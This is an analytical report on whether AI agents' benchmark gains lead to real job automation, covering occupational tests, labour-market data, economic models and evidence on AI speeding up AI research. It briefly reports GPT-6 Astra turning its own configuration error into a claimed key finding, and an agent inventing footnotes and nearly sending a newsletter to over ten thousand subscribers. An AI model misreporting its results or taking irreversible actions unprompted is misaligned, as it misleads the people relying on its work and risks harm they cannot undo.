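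### Whether different kinds of work improve together

Step 3 of the argument, that agents will soon reach human level in other domains, would look strong if every new model improved at all kinds of work and the weakest areas caught up. Mercor's three tests allow a small check of this, because all three cover the same models.

| | Banking, law and consulting | Accounting | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
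| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% | 54.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 61.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | 61.8% | 67.6% |

Opus 5.5 scored higher than its predecessor, Opus 5, by 7.7 points in banking, law and consulting, 7.3 in accounting and 3.9 in software. Mercor gives margins of error of about four to six points, so the smaller gain in software could be due to chance. These results don't show software improving first and the other professions following. But in all these fields the agent reads files and produces text, numbers or code, and one company designed all the tests.

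Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 cover more varied work. The last column below shows how much of the gap between Fable 5.1's score and 100% the new model closed. On freelance projects, for example, Fable 5.1 was 82.1 points short of 100%, and Fable 5.2 scored 23.4 points higher, closing 29% of that gap.

| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 29% |
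| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 29% |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 25% |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase, by rubric) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 12% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 52% |
| Simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 52% |

Scores rose on every test, as step 3 predicts, but how evenly they rose depends on the measure. The number of successful freelance projects more than doubled, a much larger relative gain than on the other office tests, partly because it started low. As a share of the points missing from a perfect score, the gain was the same as in business workflows and close to that in coding. Even by this measure, progress in knowledge work was less than a quarter of that in reading charts.

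Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the older Opus 5.5 still beat the new model on GDPval-AA and on one of the two AA-Briefcase measures. In both, a judge compares finished documents and chooses the better one. So a model can complete almost twice as many freelance projects as another and still produce office documents that a judge likes slightly less. This may be because ordinary office tasks leave little room for improvement, so the judge chooses based on style.

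The Remote Labor Index provides the best evidence that lagging areas catch up. In the autumn of 2025, the best scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Index's freelance projects. About thirteen months later, the best freelance score had reached 41.3%, close to GDPval's starting score. The comparison is reasonable because both scores count results at least as good as a professional's, though the tests differ in other ways and the freelance agents had better tools by then. The delay is shorter than the roughly two years METR estimated between software and computer use.

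Between the autumn and February 2026, the best GDPval score rose by 26 points and the best freelance score by less than two, so multimedia work seemed to be falling further behind before it began to catch up. A low, almost flat score is therefore weak evidence that AI will stay bad at something, particularly when nearly every attempt fails and the score doesn't reflect improvement in work that is still not good enough to sell.

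In July, the Center for AI Safety saw such improvement in the files. One client had asked for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. Animations were smoother and matched the voice-over better, and floor plans were more accurate. None of Fable 5's work in these three examples was good enough to deliver. If many other projects were similarly close to the standard, a moderate improvement in the models could have produced a large jump in the score.

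The same thing can happen to a narrower skill. OpenAI tested its models on reading printed sheet music for string quartets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1, and GPT-6 Astra, the next generation, scored 0.84. Reading printed notes differs from transcribing music from a recording, one of the freelance tasks that agents could not do in July. But the result shows that models can go from useless to quite good at part of a job in one generation.

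It is harder to tell which kinds of work still have success rates near zero. Anthropic's table gives one overall figure for the freelance projects, so the 59% that Fable 5.2 failed could be spread across all 23 fields or concentrated in a few. If they are concentrated, clients in some fields could already use an agent for most projects, while clients in others could use one for almost none. Of the scores above, only the tax result is still close to zero, largely because its pass mark is strict.

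### Work that the tests leave out

All of these tests exclude a great deal of work, mostly for practical reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour, projects that require the freelancer to deal directly with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose effects take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

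An AI may score highly in an occupation without being tested on the most important parts of the job. One GDPval task, for a supervisor at a private investigation firm, is to combine two field investigators' reports into one about an insurance claim. Supervisors do write such reports, but they also decide whom to send, notice when an investigator is cutting corners and deal with angry clients. An AI could get full marks on the task without doing any of this. Likewise, a good score on a care worker's paperwork would not show whether an AI could calm a frightened patient.

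Management is difficult to test because the results come late and depend on other people. In November 2026, Mollick tried something close to a management test by asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, wrote the first issues and prepared prices and a marketing plan.

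Mollick, who assesses business plans professionally, would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students. The model's own estimate of the business's chance of success was 20–40%. Mollick ended the experiment before the launch, partly out of concern that the business would give customers poor value for their money, so the experiment showed that the model could plan a business but did not show whether it could run one.

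Even within digital work, the tests end when the agent hands over its files. Brand and Burnham expect rising scores to go with real usefulness, but think near-perfect scores would mean that people delegate and check more of their work, not that whole professions are automated. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the organisation's own work.

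### Physical work and robots

The strongest version of the extrapolation covers all jobs, so it depends heavily on physical work, for which there is much less evidence. The RoboDojo test uses a simulated robot with two arms, which the AI controls from camera images. Anthropic ran the test itself and reports 64.9% for Fable 5.2, compared with 39.4% for Opus 5.5 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In announcements that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says Fable 5.2 did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots and has improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. Anthropic also released a video of the model controlling real robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture.

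If these results hold elsewhere, they are good evidence for step 2, the claim that what makes the models succeed is general. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 mainly for coding, science and finance, and robot control is very different from all three. Alex Albert, who works at Anthropic, went further and predicted that robotics would "fall to the bitter lesson too", referring to the view that general methods with more computing power eventually overtake methods designed for one purpose.

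A robot that can open a bottle is still far from doing most manual jobs. A video of completed tasks does not show how many attempts failed or how long they took, and a simulated robot can drop things without breaking them. A cleaner works in rooms that are arranged differently every day, and a nurse who turns a patient over has to support the weight of someone who may be in pain or suddenly move. A 65% success rate would be far too low for such work, where a mistake can do much more harm than a bad spreadsheet. Robots also have to be built, bought and maintained, so even a model with excellent control of its arms would spread through physical work more slowly than a new coding agent spreads among programmers.

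## From finished tasks to automated jobs

An employer who sees an agent do well on a professional test still has to decide whether and how to use it. Step 4 of the argument assumes that employers automate work once agents reach human level on its tasks. Work *could be* automated if an agent can do it to the required standard without a person completing or correcting it, but it *has been* automated only when an employer relies on an agent to do that.

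### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, tested whether AI could do its employees' work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six leading models attempted 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

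In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of a rubric listing what Epoch AI expects of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to a model, but no task reached that score. Colleagues would have rejected or asked for changes to all of this work if an employee had submitted it. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short when Hong repeated the exercise in November.

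A score of 65% can overstate how close AI is to automating the work, partly because some requirements are much easier than others. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and takes a person ten hours, but the 13 easiest take only two of those hours. A model that meets just those 13 scores 65% but has done only a fifth of the work.

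One failure can also make the successes worthless. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The main conclusion of such a report would be wrong even if the report were clear, complete and well formatted.

Finally, the savings are not proportional to the score. If the output often contains serious faults, an employee has to read all of it to find and fix them. Once the output is nearly always acceptable, the employer can stop checking most of it, so a large part of the savings may come from the last few points of improvement in the score.

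AI had already reached that level on one task. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed charts from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. The 65% therefore excludes the task on which AI did best. If the researchers keep removing tasks that AI can do, the score could stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

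Even chart-making is only partly automated. AI succeeded at basic charts but not at design. When Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to follow, it crammed in too much information. An Epoch AI designer given the same request produced a clean, simple chart.

The test covers 11 tasks at one research organisation and allows a single attempt without feedback, which is stricter than what most employees face. But feedback does not always make a draft usable. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on an article over two rounds. So many small errors remained that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Claude Opus 4.5 is now several generations old.

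### Reliability over many steps

Most jobs consist of many steps, and small failure rates compound. If a job needs ten steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The table shows how strongly the overall success rate depends on the reliability of each step.

| Success rate per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps | Steps an agent completes half the time |
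|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

The same arithmetic can make progress surprisingly fast. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 95% to 99%, a small gain on a test of single steps, lets it complete work with five times as many steps. One Useful Thing gives this as a reason why agents are more useful than many people expected. Another reason is that newer models often correct their own mistakes. If an agent that errs on 5% of steps fixes four out of five errors, its failure rate per step falls to 1%, and it completes ten steps 90% of the time.

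Real errors are not independent, because whether an agent understands a request can affect every step. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time when errors are independent, but 95% of the time when all the steps succeed or fail together. But if an agent does nine steps perfectly and always fails at the tenth, its average success rate per step is 90% and it never finishes the work. A high average is therefore of little use to an employer if the agent can't do one necessary step.

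### The O-ring model

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one very bad step can ruin a product however good the others are. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes David Autor as saying this implies that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps people still do become more valuable.

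*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

For example, a report might be worth $1,000 multiplied by the quality of its research, its analysis and its writing. A worker who does all three at a quality of 0.8 produces a report worth $512. If a machine then does the research perfectly, and the time saved lets the worker raise the analysis and writing to 0.9, the report is worth $810. The machine now does one of the three tasks, and the worker may well be able to ask for higher pay.

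The machine can be worth using even if its research is not as good as the worker's was. If its research has quality *m*, the report is worth *m* × $810, which is more than $512 whenever *m* is above 0.63. Below that level, using the machine makes the report worth less, so an employer should refuse it even if it is free. An agent could therefore improve for years without any effect on the job and then quickly become worth using. Gans and Goldfarb find that employers may also have to automate several tasks at once, even when the technology improves smoothly.

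This is a problem for the usual measures of *exposure*, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In the example, the job would be 67% exposed if a machine could do two of the three tasks, but employers would not necessarily need 67% fewer people. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures overstate job losses when the quality of each task affects the value of the others.

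Many jobs fit the model less neatly. A professor who fills out the annual report badly can still give an excellent lecture, so adding up the automatable tasks is more reasonable for a job like that. The model also gives a worker's value, not the number of workers an employer wants. If a firm has 100 audits to do each year, and AI lets each accountant do 10 instead of 5, the firm needs 10 accountants instead of 20, however valuable each one has become. Employment will fall unless clients want many more audits, as doctors wanted many more scans.

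A person's advantage over AI may also move from one task to another. Ho's example is Epoch AI's podcast, for which staff mostly prepare by thinking up questions. If Claude became better at this, the difficult part would be the recording, where the interviewer must understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions on the spot. Ho expects AI to overcome the last of these bottlenecks eventually, but some years after it can do the tasks he tested. People who say that a job "is just" one activity, and predict when AI will be able to do it, will tend to expect automation too early.

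### Reorganising the work around AI

The argument so far has assumed that jobs stay the same. But employers can also change the work to suit the agent, so a step that looks like a permanent obstacle may disappear or matter less. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how this happens.

Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. A company could have the data scientist check the AI's work after each of the three middle steps, or let the AI do all three in a row and have the data scientist check only the finished report. They call such a row of steps a chain.

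A chain can include steps that a person would do more efficiently. For example, the data scientist might need 20 minutes to do a simple analysis and 30 to check any piece of AI output, while the AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time and starts again after a failure. If the AI did only the analysis, checking would take an average of 33 minutes (30/0.9), which is longer than the data scientist would take to do the analysis. If the AI did only the report, checking would again average 33 minutes, for a total of 53 with the analysis. If the AI did both and the data scientist checked only the report, the average would be 37 minutes (30/0.81). The company would therefore save 16 minutes by giving the AI the analysis as well as the report.

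The choice can change abruptly. In this example, the chain is worthwhile only if the AI's success rate on the analysis is above about 62%. An improvement from 30% to 60% would not change the company's choice, but one from 60% to 65% would lead it to hand over the step. Someone who watched only how companies used AI would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump.

There is some evidence that companies already work this way. Demirer and colleagues combined task descriptions from O\*NET with ratings of what AI can do and records of how people use Claude. The steps AI performed tended to come one after another. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. AI did less of the work where the steps it was good at were scattered. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers used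 a language model to order them. They found the same patterns in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. Workflows may still differ in other ways that make AI easier to use throughout.

The theory assumes that checking a report takes the same effort however many earlier steps the AI did. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment is a counterexample. Its final report contained a confident claim about the models, and a reader would have had to look back at the settings to discover that the claim was wrong. When early errors are hard to see in the final product, employers have to keep more checks, so long chains of AI steps save less.

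Reorganisation can also take a long time. The first automatic telephone exchange opened in 1892, but operators were still connecting many American calls decades later. Automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets at first, because connecting calls affected so many other parts of a telephone company's work. It spread as the equipment improved and the markets grew.

Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. A worker who supervises an agent may need fewer skills for each task and so take on more of them, but AI may also make it cheaper to divide work among specialists. Employers have already begun to change their hiring requirements. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that 35% of entry-level job postings in 2026 required AI skills.

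### Whether software has been automated

Software is the best place to test step 4 because agents became very capable there early and companies adopted them enthusiastically. If human-level work on tasks quickly leads to automated jobs, we should see that in programming first.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. By October, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But about 88% of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

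The two figures are compatible because writing code is only part of making software. A programmer may decide what to change, explain it to an agent, reject its first attempt and accept the second without typing any code. In that case AI wrote all the code, but a person was still involved. The 88% does not show how much work people had to do. A change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that needed a day of repairs, so people's share of the work could fall a lot without changing the figure much. This programming does not meet the definition of general automation used here, although the programmer's job has changed a great deal.

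Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for firm-wide changes, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks themselves, and it remained when the researchers excluded technology companies.

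The gap has since widened. According to later figures from the same research, reported in *The Capability Transfer*, employment of this age group fell by 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew by 10% in the least exposed. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% from its peak in late 2022 to September 2025. At the same firms, employment of older developers grew by 6% to 12%, according to Stanford figures reported in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026).

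Total employment can therefore rise while employment among young people falls. If a tenth of developers were aged 22 to 25, and their number fell by 20% while the number of other developers rose by 6%, the total would still rise by about 3%. Lemire (2026) reports in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that the United States had more developers per capita in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000. More recently, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a 15% rise in American software job listings, led by senior and AI-related roles. Listings are only a rough guide to hiring, since employers do not fill them all.

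This pattern is roughly what the O-ring model predicts. New programmers often get small, clearly described tasks with a definite answer, and Epoch AI found that models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Experienced programmers decide what to build and notice when a plausible result is wrong, and their judgement becomes more valuable when code is easy to produce.

It is uncertain how much of the fall AI caused. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) points out that conditions in exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, as interest rates rose and companies reversed some of their pandemic hiring. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a national household survey and also found that young people in exposed jobs had fared worse than others. But the number of young people in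 those jobs had hardly changed, so much of the gap came from growth elsewhere.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in unemployment among new graduates as a whole in June to August 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment. But programmers are a small share of all graduates, so the survey could easily miss a problem confined to them.

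There is good evidence that employers have shifted towards experienced programmers, and it is reasonable to think that AI contributed. There is little sign that AI has replaced programmers as a whole. But the detailed figures for developers end in September 2025, just before the coding agents that impressed Shih and Shumer, and well before models that can finish a week's work. Those agents could have begun to have a large effect on programmers' jobs that these data don't show. A fall in junior hiring could also have a delayed effect, by leaving fewer experienced programmers in the 2030s.

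### Which occupations hand work to agents

Programmers are unusual in how readily they use AI. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) compares occupations by distinguishing what AI can do, what the available tools make possible, what workers use AI for, and what they delegate to it. In law, for instance, a model might be able to draft wills before any company sells a tool for it. When a tool becomes available, a lawyer might try it once out of curiosity without delegating every will to an agent.

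Lee and colleagues measured delegation by collecting skills (instruction files for agents). They began with 3.8 million files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and kept about 888,000 that were usable and related to work. They used a language model to measure how closely each file's description matched nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks, and combined the results into a score for each of 748 occupations.

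The scores were closer to estimates of what AI can do than to records of what people ask chatbots about. Lee and colleagues explain that asking a chatbot a question takes almost no effort, but setting up an agent takes more, so people do it only where the agent is likely to succeed. This gives some support to step 4, because it suggests that people use AI more for work it can do well. The scores differed sharply from a well-known 2017 forecast of which occupations computers would automate, which is a reason to be cautious about lists of jobs that AI will supposedly eliminate.

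The connection between ability and delegation was weaker at the top of the labour market. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, better-paid ones had higher scores, but the pattern reversed for those that require a master's degree or more. The limits of the available tools did not explain the difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that the work may be hard to describe in advance, or that these professionals have enough control over their work to choose how quickly to delegate it. Better models might solve the first problem, but may make little difference if professionals are choosing to wait.

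These scores measure adoption only indirectly. Most people who publish skills are technically skilled early users, so a programmer may have written a file for legal research that no lawyer has opened. Surgeons and judges may also use agents without publishing skills. The researchers found similar patterns in a separate collection from the Manus Skills Marketplace, but its users may be just as unusual.

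### Liability, licences and customers

Liability can make an agent unattractive even when it is usually right. Suppose an agent saves a law firm $200 on each contract, but in one contract out of 100 it misses a clause that a lawyer would have caught, at a cost of $30,000. The added loss averages $300 per contract, so the firm would lose money by using the agent. If lawyers missed the clause equally often, the agent would add no losses and the firm would save the $200. The firm may still refuse to use it if its insurer covers only contracts that a lawyer has reviewed. Many malpractice insurers set a similar condition for scans.

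A task is not automated if a person has to watch the agent do it, even when the agent makes no mistakes. Mistakes that cannot be undone call for particular caution. Ho had an agent copy an article into the software that Epoch AI uses for its newsletter, and the agent invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. It did not press the button, but the risk made Ho watch closely.

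Licensing rules usually determine who may approve work, not how many people have to do it. An AI agent might prepare annual reports that previously took a team of ten, with one licensed accountant signing them. How many of the ten keep their jobs depends on how carefully the accountant has to check the agent's work and whether the firm finds more clients.

Customers' preferences matter most when a person's attention is part of what they are paying for. Someone who buys a logo may care only about the finished file, whereas a patient in pain may want a nurse to listen even if a machine could give the same advice. Preferences can change with price, however. Many people who would prefer a human tutor cannot afford one, so their only alternative to an AI tutor may be having no tutor.

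All three obstacles are fairly weak in software. Programmers need no licence, companies can test a change and often reverse it, and customers rarely know or care who wrote the code. Yet even Google DeepMind still had people involved in most code changes. In medicine, law or auditing, where the obstacles are stronger, employers will probably take longer to rely on agents that can do the work.

Jobs won't necessarily disappear in the order that AI learns to do them. When software becomes cheaper, companies may want much more of it, which helps programmers keep their jobs. But a company with satisfied customers has little use for more support calls, even if they become cheaper, so it may cut its support staff, as Salesforce did. AI can therefore cause larger job losses in another field than in programming, even if it is better at programming.

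## Whether automating software and AI research leads to everything else

AI's success in programming could lead to the automation of other work, even work that does not resemble programming, in two ways. An agent can write programs that do other computer work, such as analysing data or preparing documents. It can also speed up AI research, which may then produce better AI for every domain.

### Code as a tool for office work

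An AI agent that can write short programs can do a lot of office work. If a manager asks why travel costs went up, the agent can write a script that reads 4,000 expense claims, groups them by department and draws a chart, and the manager never has to see the script. It can also use scripts to fill in 300 forms or compare two versions of a budget. It can check some of its work as programmers do, for instance with a script that tests whether every figure in a report matches the spreadsheet.

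OpenAI's Codex began as a coding agent, but non-developers have taken it up quickly. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of weekly non-developer users rose 137-fold among individual customers, 189-fold in customer organisations and 12-fold inside OpenAI between August 2025 and early June 2026. In all three groups, it grew faster than the number of developers using Codex.

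OpenAI's engineers were mostly using Codex instead of ChatGPT by December 2025, and its lawyers, recruiters and finance staff followed around April 2026. Codex now produces more than 85% of the average employee's AI output, measured in tokens (fragments of words). Over a quarter of business staff's work with Codex was engineering or coding. This technical work is the clearest sign of the first route, since many of these employees would once have needed a technical colleague's help to do it.

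None of these figures measures the quality of the work. A lawyer who needs three tries to get a correct contract summary uses about three times as many tokens as one who gets it on the first try. Counting tokens also exaggerates agents' share of the work, because an agent produces a lot of text on the way to a result. If an employee gets 19 chatbot answers of 500 tokens each and gives an agent one job that takes 54,000 tokens, the agent accounts for 85% of the tokens but 5% of the requests.

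The figures on task length have a similar weakness. By May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated those lengths, and OpenAI warns that they are not exact. A user counts toward that share even if all their other requests were short or the agent failed at the long one. OpenAI also sells Codex and gives its staff easy access to it, so an ordinary company may adopt it more slowly.

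Some of the growth in users might have happened without any success in coding. Among finance, marketing and operations staff at OpenAI, the largest category of Codex work was ordinary knowledge work. A model that had only become better at reading and planning would have attracted them too. The share of business work that involved code is therefore better evidence for the causal claim than user growth is.

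Automating software and AI research would lead only to the automation of work that a computer can deliver. An agent could write a program that plans a ward's shifts, but a nurse would still have to turn a patient over. Even in work done on a computer, the ability to write code does not bring good taste with it, as Fable 5.1's poor graphic design for Epoch AI showed.

### The argument through AI research

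The second route could go much further, because it does not depend on finding tasks in a nurse's work that a program can do. It has four premises:

1. AI does the tasks of AI research.
2. This speeds up AI progress overall.
3. The faster progress reaches domains with little data and no cheap checks.
4. It arrives there soon.

The first two were already in dispute when researchers met for the workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026). Some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. Much better evidence has come out since.

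### Whether AI can do the research

AI researchers choose a problem, design experiments, write the code to run them and decide what the results mean. Agents now do much of the coding, though at Google DeepMind people still steer or contribute to most code changes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can also design experiments and interpret them. Each model planned its experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so better coding skill gave no advantage.

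The test has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, each with a budget of 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours on the chip to match a score that took an expert the full 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient than the experts, but perhaps only slightly.

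How fast models are improving at this depends on the measure. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

Both trends can be true if extra computing brings less and less benefit. At the slower rate, a final score rises by about 15% in three months, say from 60 to 69. If an expert would have to double the computing to gain those nine points, a model that gains them has become twice as efficient. Early on, when points are easier to gain, nine points might require only a little more computing. The sudden rise in efficiency could therefore come partly from models reaching the harder part of each task, and does not prove that they have begun to improve faster.

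Sherburn gave every model its problem, but a researcher also has to choose one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this by giving six of them the research literature up to 2025 and comparing their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method counts a good idea that nobody published as a miss, so it may underrate the models.

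Anthropic instead used researchers' preferences, in a test of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. In 60% of the pairs, Claude Fable 5 picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other human researchers would agree with the experienced researchers' choices an estimated 77% of the time. Random guessing would do as well as Fable 5 about 3% of the time.

AI can do a large and growing share of research tasks, but it is weaker at deciding what to work on. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that researchers there did describe "signs of life".

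### Whether progress as a whole has sped up

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

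The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The two figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

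METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress now runs at twice the old pace, it would run at 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The acceleration is clear only from the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the publicly available models alone could show one jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise an unchanged pace.

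METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which is some reassurance. Anthropic had also been cautious about its own figures. The public version of its August document said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

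Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

AI improves through better methods and more computing for training. Suppose methods contributed 60% of the past pace of progress and computing contributed 40%. If computing keeps growing as before, doubling the pace would require methods to contribute 160% of the old pace, so they would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast.

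Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. Making discovery 2.7 times as fast then takes about seven times as much labour (2.7²). Cotra gives a range of four to nine for this stage and raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve.

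The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a labour gain of about three, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

A tenfold gain would also be hard to achieve with better coding alone. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, pointed out that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code does not mean eight times as much research. If researchers spend half their time on coding and AI makes that part instant, they can finish at most twice as many projects. To work ten times as fast, they would need AI to take over or speed up at least 90% of their work, which almost certainly includes some of the judgement that public models are still bad at. Anthropic's internal models may be better at it, or the true gain may be less than tenfold.

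By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers its newest model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported that the company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and that the company credited the new model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

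Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and an executive has a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but the situation may also have changed since the October report.

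AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, though by how much is very uncertain. It has not clearly sped up progress across the industry. This may be because Anthropic uses its agents more heavily, or because its research depends less on computing power than Google's does.

### What other work needs besides better models

The third premise is the weakest because the acceleration was measured only on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted that restriction when it summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Bot Mutiny notes that METR itself considers the link to broader real-world capability uncertain.

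Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, success in a domain where scores rise slowly with general capability might take nearly 11 years to go from 5% to 95% if capability keeps growing at its 2025 pace. Doubling that pace would cut the time to about five and a half years. But faster growth in general capability would not shorten the wait if something else is holding the domain back.

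Nursing has several such obstacles to automation. Hospital notes record that a nurse turned a patient at three in the morning, but not where the nurse's hands were or how the patient's weight shifted. A developer would have to collect that information on wards, with the patients' consent. Somebody would also have to build strong, gentle and affordable machines, and regulators, hospitals and patients would all have to accept the machines.

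Trials take time even when the machine works perfectly. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures fewer than one in 10,000 of the patients it turns, a trial must include about 30,000 turns without an injury. Ten robots that each turn ten patients a day would need 300 days. More robots would shorten the trial, but a more intelligent model would not, and a major change to the robot could mean starting again.

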